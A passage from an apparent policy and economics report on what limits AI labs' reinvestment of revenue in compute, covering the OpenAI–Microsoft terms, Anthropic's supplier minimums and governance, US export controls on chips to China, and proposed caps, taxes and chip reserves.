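| Exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models | Until April 2026 | Yes, through lost sales | Partly, since those models ran on Azure |
| $250 billion Azure commitment | Since October 2025 | It commits future income | Yes, for that $250 billion |

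The revenue share weakened the loop most directly. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). The hypothetical firm that earned $1.50 for every dollar of compute could grow by at most 50% a year. If a supplier took 20% of its revenue, the firm would keep $1.20, and its maximum growth would fall by three-fifths, to 20% a year.

OpenAI also paid Microsoft for most of its compute. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports of OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs. About half of the costs went to Microsoft, so Microsoft received more from OpenAI that year than OpenAI received from all its customers.

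Since April 2026, the total revenue share OpenAI owes Microsoft has been capped, reportedly at $38 billion. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimated saving of $97 billion for OpenAI through 2030. That estimate implies that OpenAI would have paid $135 billion without the cap, which at a 20% share requires $675 billion in revenue, or an average of about $135 billion a year over five years. If revenue is instead $35 billion in 2026 and $50 billion a year after that, OpenAI would owe $47 billion without the cap, and the saving would be only $9 billion. The cap helps OpenAI most if it grows quickly, because it owes Microsoft no share of further revenue once it has paid $38 billion.

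The AGI clause gave OpenAI another way to end the payments. Under the early terms, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had built AGI, and Microsoft would have no rights to that technology. From October 2025, a panel of independent experts had to confirm the claim, and confirmation would have ended the revenue share. At $50 billion of annual revenue, this would have saved OpenAI $10 billion a year, so OpenAI had a reason to claim AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the claim. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that the payments would continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress.

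OpenAI's old corporate structure capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The caps didn't reduce OpenAI's chip budget, because it had no profits to pay out and a company that reinvests everything never reaches such a cap. But they probably made outside money harder to raise, since investors pay less for shares with limited returns. OpenAI dropped the caps in October 2025.

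Microsoft's exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models limited the income OpenAI could spend on computing power. Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, complained in an April 2026 memo that the partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers. Anthropic was getting nearly half of its revenue through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Exclusivity may therefore have helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI, although nobody has published how many customers OpenAI lost because of it.

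Microsoft gave up the exclusive right that month. In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure in most cases. Microsoft can also affect OpenAI's chip purchases without a contractual right to do so. The Information reported that Broadcom would finance an $18 billion batch of chips for OpenAI only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of them.

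### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

OpenAI made its deal with Amazon before Microsoft had released it from the old terms. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, according to index.vn. OpenAI also planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action.

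Amazon provided $15 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI at the start. The other $35 billion, more than a quarter of the $122 billion OpenAI announced for the whole funding round, reportedly depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or achieving AGI. OpenAI's extra spending on Amazon's cloud averages $12.5 billion a year, so the first $15 billion covers little more than one year of it, and the full $50 billion would cover four.

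OpenAI now plans to list in 2027, so it may have to pay Amazon from other sources until then. The condition also delays Amazon's investment until OpenAI can sell shares to the public, when it will need the money less. Although the Microsoft agreement no longer has an AGI clause, OpenAI still has a financial incentive to say that it has built AGI, because doing so could release $35 billion from Amazon.

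### Anthropic's minimum payments

Anthropic's contracts let it buy from several suppliers at once, but it must spend a minimum amount with the largest ones. The table lists these minimums from the public prospectus, as reported by Hindustan Times, and the start and end dates from the September draft, as reported by CNA. The yearly averages are calculated as if payments were spread evenly.

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
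|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $7 billion |

Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes the "true-up" clause that enforces Amazon's minimum. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would owe Amazon the remaining $30 billion and get nothing for it. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. The Google contract has a similar shortfall clause, and the Microsoft contract has a similar limit on cancellation.

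A true-up charges a lab for any shortfall in its committed spending, which discourages it from switching compute suppliers without forbidding it. Suppose Anthropic has planned $16 billion of work on Google's cloud for a year, and another supplier offers to do it for $11 billion. If Anthropic switches and can't make up the spending with Google in later years, it pays $27 billion instead of $16 billion. The clause also removes most of the financial incentive to use less compute, because Anthropic pays for the capacity even if it sits idle. In that respect, these contracts force Anthropic to keep reinvesting its revenue in compute.

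Anthropic accepts contracts that limit how it spends its income because suppliers build capacity for customers who can't back out of their commitments. Amazon has dedicated its Rainier data-centre campus to training and running Anthropic's models, so a rival can't outbid Anthropic for that capacity from one month to the next.

The drawback is that Anthropic has committed revenue it hasn't yet earned. The three minimums average about $34 billion a year, half of its annualised third-quarter revenue. They would take a quarter of its revenue if that doubled and all of it if it halved. Anthropic must also pay for the leases. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals, which include some of these minimums, will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, or about one and a half times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

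Anthropic can draw up to another $77 billion from its suppliers Amazon, Google and Broadcom, which have agreed to buy its convertible notes. Google's $20 billion depends on performance targets. Amazon's $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones. The remaining $42 billion would come from Broadcom.

Anthropic can borrow more from Amazon as new computing capacity starts running and its bill rises. It can't draw the money earlier to buy chips from another supplier. Mint writes that Anthropic has to meet the milestones that release the credit, whereas Cape Fear Advisors, working from Amazon's quarterly report, describes them as deliveries of compute by Amazon. If Cape Fear Advisors is right, a late data centre would delay both the chips and the loan. The credit expires in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing and almost seven years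 before the spending commitment ends.

### Who could stop the spending

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic warns investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* This legal status lets directors turn down a profitable compute contract but doesn't oblige them to. Directors who think a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones could cite the same purpose as a reason to buy more chips.

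Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more definite powers. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and the trust's single Class T share lets them elect four of the seven directors. The trust can remove those four, but it can't dismiss the chief executive or veto a contract, so it could stop a purchase only if directors were willing to vote the purchase down.

Even the trust's majority on the board has been fragile. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, pointed out that one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, held the deciding vote in a tie.

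The seven co-founders control most other shareholder decisions. Their Founder LLC holds one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. loops found no such power in the charter that applied before the listing and assumed it was in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

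Public shareholders have much less influence. Some may eventually want Anthropic to buy fewer chips and pay dividends, but The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) notes that they can't outvote either the founders or the trust. The founders' share will lapse after most of them have left. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains, so replacing the old directors would take years.

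No public record shows that the trust has blocked a compute purchase. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that directors appointed by the trust first became a majority in April 2026. Anthropic signed its agreements with SpaceX between May and October. The directors may have rejected other deals in private, but they evidently didn't stop the SpaceX deal, which was one of the largest.

The founders are best placed to stop reinvestment but have little wish to do it alone. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Its prospectus describes AI that helps improve AI as necessary for the company to keep up with its rivals.

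A decision to stop would also take years to have its full effect. Anthropic has committed to spend about $70 billion in the twelve months after September, nearly all of it on compute. In the third quarter, it was spending on compute at a rate of about $39 billion a year. Even if the board approved no new contracts, that spending could still rise by almost 80% if suppliers delivered on time.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and could replace them if they approved too much spending. Its safety committee can also hold back a new model, which would reduce the income available for chips. But the foundation owned about a quarter of the business after the October 2025 restructuring, so a slowdown would probably reduce its wealth.

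The nonprofit's board used its power most forcefully in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. The directors said he had not been consistently candid with them, and they did not cite compute spending as a reason. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. There is no public sign that the foundation has refused a compute contract since.

### Terms that gave way and terms that stayed

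OpenAI's history supports the view that a contract limits a lab only until the limit holds the lab back too much. Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive supplier when OpenAI wanted more chips than Microsoft was ready to provide. The caps on investors' returns ended when OpenAI needed larger investments, and Microsoft's exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models ended two months after OpenAI's deal with Amazon. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune that if the structure made a good stock market listing difficult, OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement.

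But Microsoft received something for most of these concessions. It got the $250 billion commitment, and later an end to its own payments and a revenue share that won't end early if AGI is achieved. It also owns about 27% of OpenAI, so roughly $26 billion of the estimated $97 billion saving from the ceiling would indirectly belong to Microsoft. The 20% rate has not changed. Most of the restrictions on where OpenAI could buy compute are gone, but most of its payment obligations remain or have grown.

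Anthropic's minimum payments haven't been tested in the same way. The company has wanted more compute than it could get, so the minimums have barely constrained it. During a shortage, Google or Amazon could release Anthropic from part of its contract and rent the chips to another customer. In a slump, they might have no other customer, so they would have the most reason to insist on payment when Anthropic could least afford it.

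The suppliers' shares in Anthropic give them a reason to compromise. Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion at the listing price, so it would make little sense for Amazon to force Anthropic into bankruptcy over an average year's minimum payment of $11 billion. Amazon could accept later payments or take more shares instead of cash. Anthropic would then keep its compute through the slump, but its suppliers would own more of the company.

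## Government limits on turning AI profits into compute

A lab and its supplier can renegotiate a contract, but they can't waive a government ban. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These export controls are the clearest case of a government preventing companies from turning money into compute, because a Chinese company can't lawfully get around them by offering a higher price.

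### What Chinese companies can buy and rent

The H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, is the best AI chip that the United States has let Nvidia sell in China. It is two generations behind Nvidia's newest line. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, stopped refusing such sales by default and began reviewing them case by case.

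Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Exports must not reduce the supply for American customers, China may get at most half as many chips as those customers do, and the chips incur a 25% tariff when they pass through the United States for testing. Saif Khan, a former White House official quoted in The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*, estimated that these terms would allow about two million chips, as much compute as a typical American frontier company owned.

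Far fewer chips arrived in China than the US had approved for sale. The table combines delivery figures from Financial Express with records that a House of Representatives committee released in November, as reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

| Stage | H200s and similar chips |
|---|---|
| Requests to ship to China, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
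| American approvals in those months | 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Obtained by several large Chinese internet companies | about 10,000 each |

The US government approved only a quarter of Chinese companies' requests to buy NVIDIA's H200 chips, and the Chinese government then held up most of the approved purchases. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reports that buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wants them to use domestic chips and worries about hidden vulnerabilities in American ones.

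Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales under these licences in the three months to October. That is only about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each, so Nvidia had probably not yet booked most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold. It stopped the shipments in November without giving a reason.

Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. A 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't specify whether that covered renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became among the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

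In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced US AI chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By comparison, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

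Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also covers models that a data centre trains for a Chinese company, so a lab can't avoid the rule by paying someone else to do the training. Commercial recommender systems are exempt, which presumably allows ByteDance, TikTok's parent, to keep renting chips to choose videos for its users.

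The legal basis for the ban on remote access is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that its rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity, and that the agency had supported a bill to extend them. BIS now says the ban has applied since 2023. A data-centre owner that took BIS to court could cite the agency's earlier advice.

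### How Chinese labs get by

Chinese labs are turning to domestic chips. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that other labs would have to rely more on Chinese chips too. Low production volume has been a problem, though. In mid-2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that Huawei's chips matched Nvidia's best in some respects but Huawei made fewer of them.

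Developers can also respond to these limits by building models that need less compute. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model is used for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) but uses only 50 billion for each token, it does about a twentieth of the arithmetic of a model that uses them all, though it still needs enough memory to hold the whole trillion.

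Publishing a model's weights also helps, because companies with plenty of Nvidia chips can then serve its users. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it admitted that its own service was very slow. Firms abroad could run the same model on chips that Moonshot couldn't buy, but they also collected the customers' payments.

Opinions differ on how much the controls still achieve. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) argues that Chinese labs have adapted so thoroughly that further tightening brings less benefit. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Shanghai venture capitalist Bob Chen calls the latest measures a "total lockdown" in the short term.

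Early evidence supports Chen's view. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones in September and could fall up to nine months behind. Part of that increase would come from American labs' efforts to stop distillation, not from a shortage of chips.

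### Too few chips or too little money

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much revenue from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. 张 (2026), in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, gives the annualised figures: ByteDance earned about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Zhipu $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mostly cover sales of model access, so they leave out what AI adds to their advertising and cloud businesses.

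Chinese models earn less than American ones despite heavy use. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports that Chinese models process 46.4% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models, while American models process 35.7%. Anthropic alone receives more than half the money with 14.8% of the tokens. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) puts the cost of a typical task at 4 to 50 cents on a Chinese model and $2 to $4 on Claude.

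Open weights keep down the prices developers can charge for access to their models. Zhipu put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter in late August 2026 and published its weights at the same time. Within 20 days, 26 other companies were selling access to the model, eight of them for less than Zhipu charged. Use of the model rose by 17%, but Zhipu's share of it fell from 88% to 22%, so Zhipu processed about 70% fewer tokens.

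The next table compares money with compute. The investment estimates come from the research firm Rhodium Group, as reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The last row uses Dylan Patel's estimates of power capacity.

| Measure, 2026 | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of leading labs | $11 billion (six firms) | $105 billion (two firms) | 10% |
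| Investment in AI infrastructure | $139 billion | about $800 billion | 17% |
| Power capacity of one leading lab | 0.1–0.2 GW | about 3.7 GW (Anthropic) | 3–5% |

If China could buy chips as freely as American companies do, its $139 billion would pay for about a sixth as much new infrastructure as the United States is building. Smaller budgets therefore explain most of the gap between the two countries. If China builds less than a sixth as much, the controls explain the difference. Nobody has measured that difference well, but it could be large, since B300 racks on China's black market cost nearly five times the normal price.

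How much a company spends on chips depends partly on how many it is allowed to buy. Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips and got approval for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. At $30,000 each, the full order would have cost $28.5 billion and the approved chips $2.3 billion. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan, or about $19 billion, in the year to March 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. It would have needed more money for the full order, but its budget could have covered far more chips than it was allowed to buy.

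Income would be the tighter limit for a start-up that relied on its sales. Zhipu had a gross margin of about 26% in the first half of 2026. At that margin, $1.8 billion of annual revenue leaves roughly $470 million, which would rent 30 to 47 megawatts for research at Patel's prices if Zhipu paid no salaries. But Zhipu also has outside funding. Together with MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, it raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025.

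As that money arrived, the lack of chips probably became the main constraint for the start-ups too, especially after the November rule. Logan Wright of Rhodium doubts that investors will stay so generous. He told CNBC that the state had helped pay for hardware but would probably not finance the labs directly, according to TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować* (2026).

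The two causes also reinforce each other. A lab with too few chips serves fewer customers and trains weaker models, which it has to sell for less. It may also publish its weights so that others can serve its users. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress, suggests another reason to publish weights, which is that cheap open models spread quickly through China's factories and strengthen its manufacturing. Chinese labs might therefore earn little from each task even if they could buy every chip they wanted.

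The controls don't slow the leading American labs and may help them. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in a year, or 10% to 14% of its sales at the latest quarterly rate. Nvidia said it would lose nothing because other customers were waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If supply is fixed and Chinese demand of that size disappears, other buyers can get 11% to 17% more chips for the same money.

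### Limits that apply at home

No law in force in the United States or the European Union caps the amount or share of the world's compute that one private company may own or rent. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks. Its developer must assess those risks and report serious incidents, but can still train a larger model. A California law that took effect in 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

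The nearest American precedent was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have stopped a large cloud company with a worldwide licence from placing more than 7% of its AI compute in any one of a long list of countries. The rule limited where a company could put its chips, but the company could still have bought as many as it liked for use at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

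States and towns can restrict data centres, however. In August 2026 Texas ordered a pause on grid approvals. Such a pause delays new sites but does not affect operating ones, so a company with a finished data centre gains an advantage over one still waiting for a connection. A developer with its own gas plant, like Crusoe at Abilene, depends less on the grid, and others can build in another state.

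Local bans on new data centers are scattered, and they delay the whole industry more than any one company. If every state stopped new data centers at once, the fastest-growing labs would lose the most, because they could gain share of computing power only by taking over other tenants' capacity.

Competition law could in principle single out the leading company, but it mainly punishes conduct. Under American law, it is legal for a company to reach a dominant position through better products or good management.

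A rival could complain that the leader was buying up chips to deprive it of them. The Supreme Court set a demanding test for such complaints in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), in which a sawmill accused a larger competitor of bidding up the price of logs to drive it out of business. The Court ruled that the smaller mill had to show that its competitor was selling the resulting timber at a loss and would probably recover the loss later. Anthropic earns more than its compute costs, so a case against it would be hard to win. OpenAI's compute bill exceeds its revenue, so it comes closer to meeting the loss requirement. A rival would still have to show that OpenAI could recover the loss later by paying less for chips.

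Merger review covers purchases of companies and stakes in them, but not ordinary purchases of goods. A lab could therefore buy or rent most of the world's chips without a merger filing.

Regulators have looked instead at cloud companies' investments in labs. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and costly for a lab to change suppliers. The report did not require any changes. Britain's competition authority examined the same three partnerships and found that none qualified for a merger investigation.

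The most prominent federal measure of 2026 is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these commitments limit chip purchases, and a court couldn't enforce them. An auditor might still have an indirect effect by persuading a board to delay a model, and therefore the income it was supposed to earn.

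### Pausing training while the orders continue

The labs stopped some work in 2026. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused other training of its most capable models, as well as tests and internal uses in which the models operated software tools. Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks that summer.

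OpenAI's compute commitments kept growing throughout, and Anthropic's compute spending rose by 75% between the second and third quarters. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute for the year, so two weeks of compute cost it about $1.9 billion, whether or not it uses the chips.

If customers are waiting, a training pause can even bring in money until the next model is late.

A pause in buying compute would have a delayed effect, because research could continue on existing chips and capacity would fall short only once the missing orders were due to arrive. Anthropic orders most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so a halt to new orders in December 2026 would mainly reduce its capacity in 2028. Restricting orders would therefore suit a government worried about concentration in a few years, but stopping the loop quickly would require restricting the use of installed chips.

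### An international cap on compute

An international agreement could limit the size of training runs, each project's total compute, or each project's share of the world's compute. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of their peak speed, the 100,000 H100s that xAI had in September 2024 could perform that many operations in about seven hours.

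Supporters of a treaty can point out that compute is easier to control than software. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, large data centres are visible in satellite images, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already expects suppliers to find out who uses the chips they export. Each lab also fears that the others will continue if it stops, and a treaty would solve this problem, which no lab can solve alone.

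Better algorithms are the hardest problem for a fixed cap. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after three years a permitted training run achieves as much as one 27 times larger would have at the start. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research. They would also have to trust each other's inspections, and American and Chinese officials can't even agree on the sale of older chips.

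A cap on training runs limits every lab, though the leader reaches it first, while a cap on each company's share of the world's compute slows only the leader and may free chips for rivals. The effect of a share cap depends on whether it covers ownership or use. At the end of 2025, a 15% cap on ownership would have forced Google to sell data centres, since it owned about a quarter of the world's compute, but a 15% cap on use would probably have affected no lab. A lab at the cap could still grow as fast as the world's total compute, so a share cap does not address the danger of very capable AI itself.

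American officials have already considered limiting how many chips each foreign company can buy. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) describes a possible cap of 75,000 chips per Chinese customer, Nvidia and AMD chips combined. However, Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries. Either the cap never applied or BIS counted the subsidiaries separately. A treaty would need firm rules on subsidiaries and on suppliers that run a lab's models on their own chips.

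### Taking part of a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, for example those above 1% of world output. Such a promise costs a company little today because the company will probably never earn enough to have to pay. If it does, the money can go to people who lost income because of AI.

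The clause would take effect too late to limit compute. Its profit threshold, one per cent of world output, is more than $1 trillion a year, over three times Nvidia's annualised operating profit in the October quarter. A lab that spends all its income on compute also reports little or no profit, however large it becomes.

A tax on high profits has the same weakness and might encourage more spending. Suppose a lab has $100 billion of revenue, $30 billion of other costs and $50 billion of rented compute. A 50% tax on its $20 billion profit takes $10 billion. If the lab spends the $20 billion on more rented compute instead, it owes nothing and has 40% more compute. A 10% tax on revenue would take $10 billion either way.

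A 10% tax on revenue above $50 billion would hit the leader hardest. At the run rates of autumn 2026, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a year on the roughly $31 billion above that threshold, and OpenAI would pay almost nothing. But if the tax covered only AI sales, it would slow Anthropic, which relies on customers' payments to buy computing power, and help Google and Meta, which could keep buying chips with untaxed advertising money.

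### Deciding who gets chips first

During a shortage, a government can also decide who gets chips first. The January 2026 export rule already does this by protecting supply for American customers. The same method could reserve part of the output for universities, public bodies and small labs, which would otherwise lose out to buyers who order tens of thousands of chips at a time.

If a lab accounts for a third of all spending on chips and every chip is for sale, it gets 33% of them. If a fifth of the chips are reserved for others and the lab still accounts for a third of the spending on the rest, it gets about 27% of the total. A reserve therefore slows the largest buyers without reducing the world's supply, and it gives outsiders compute to test the leader's models.

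The main objection to reserving chips for small labs is that someone has to decide which labs qualify. A small lab could make a large profit by renting its reserved chips to the leading lab, so the government would need the same checks on end users that it now applies to data centres in Malaysia. Chipmakers might also build less if they had to sell part of their output below the market price. A rule that only puts American buyers ahead of foreign ones avoids most of these problems, but it leaves a leading American lab free to outbid other domestic buyers.
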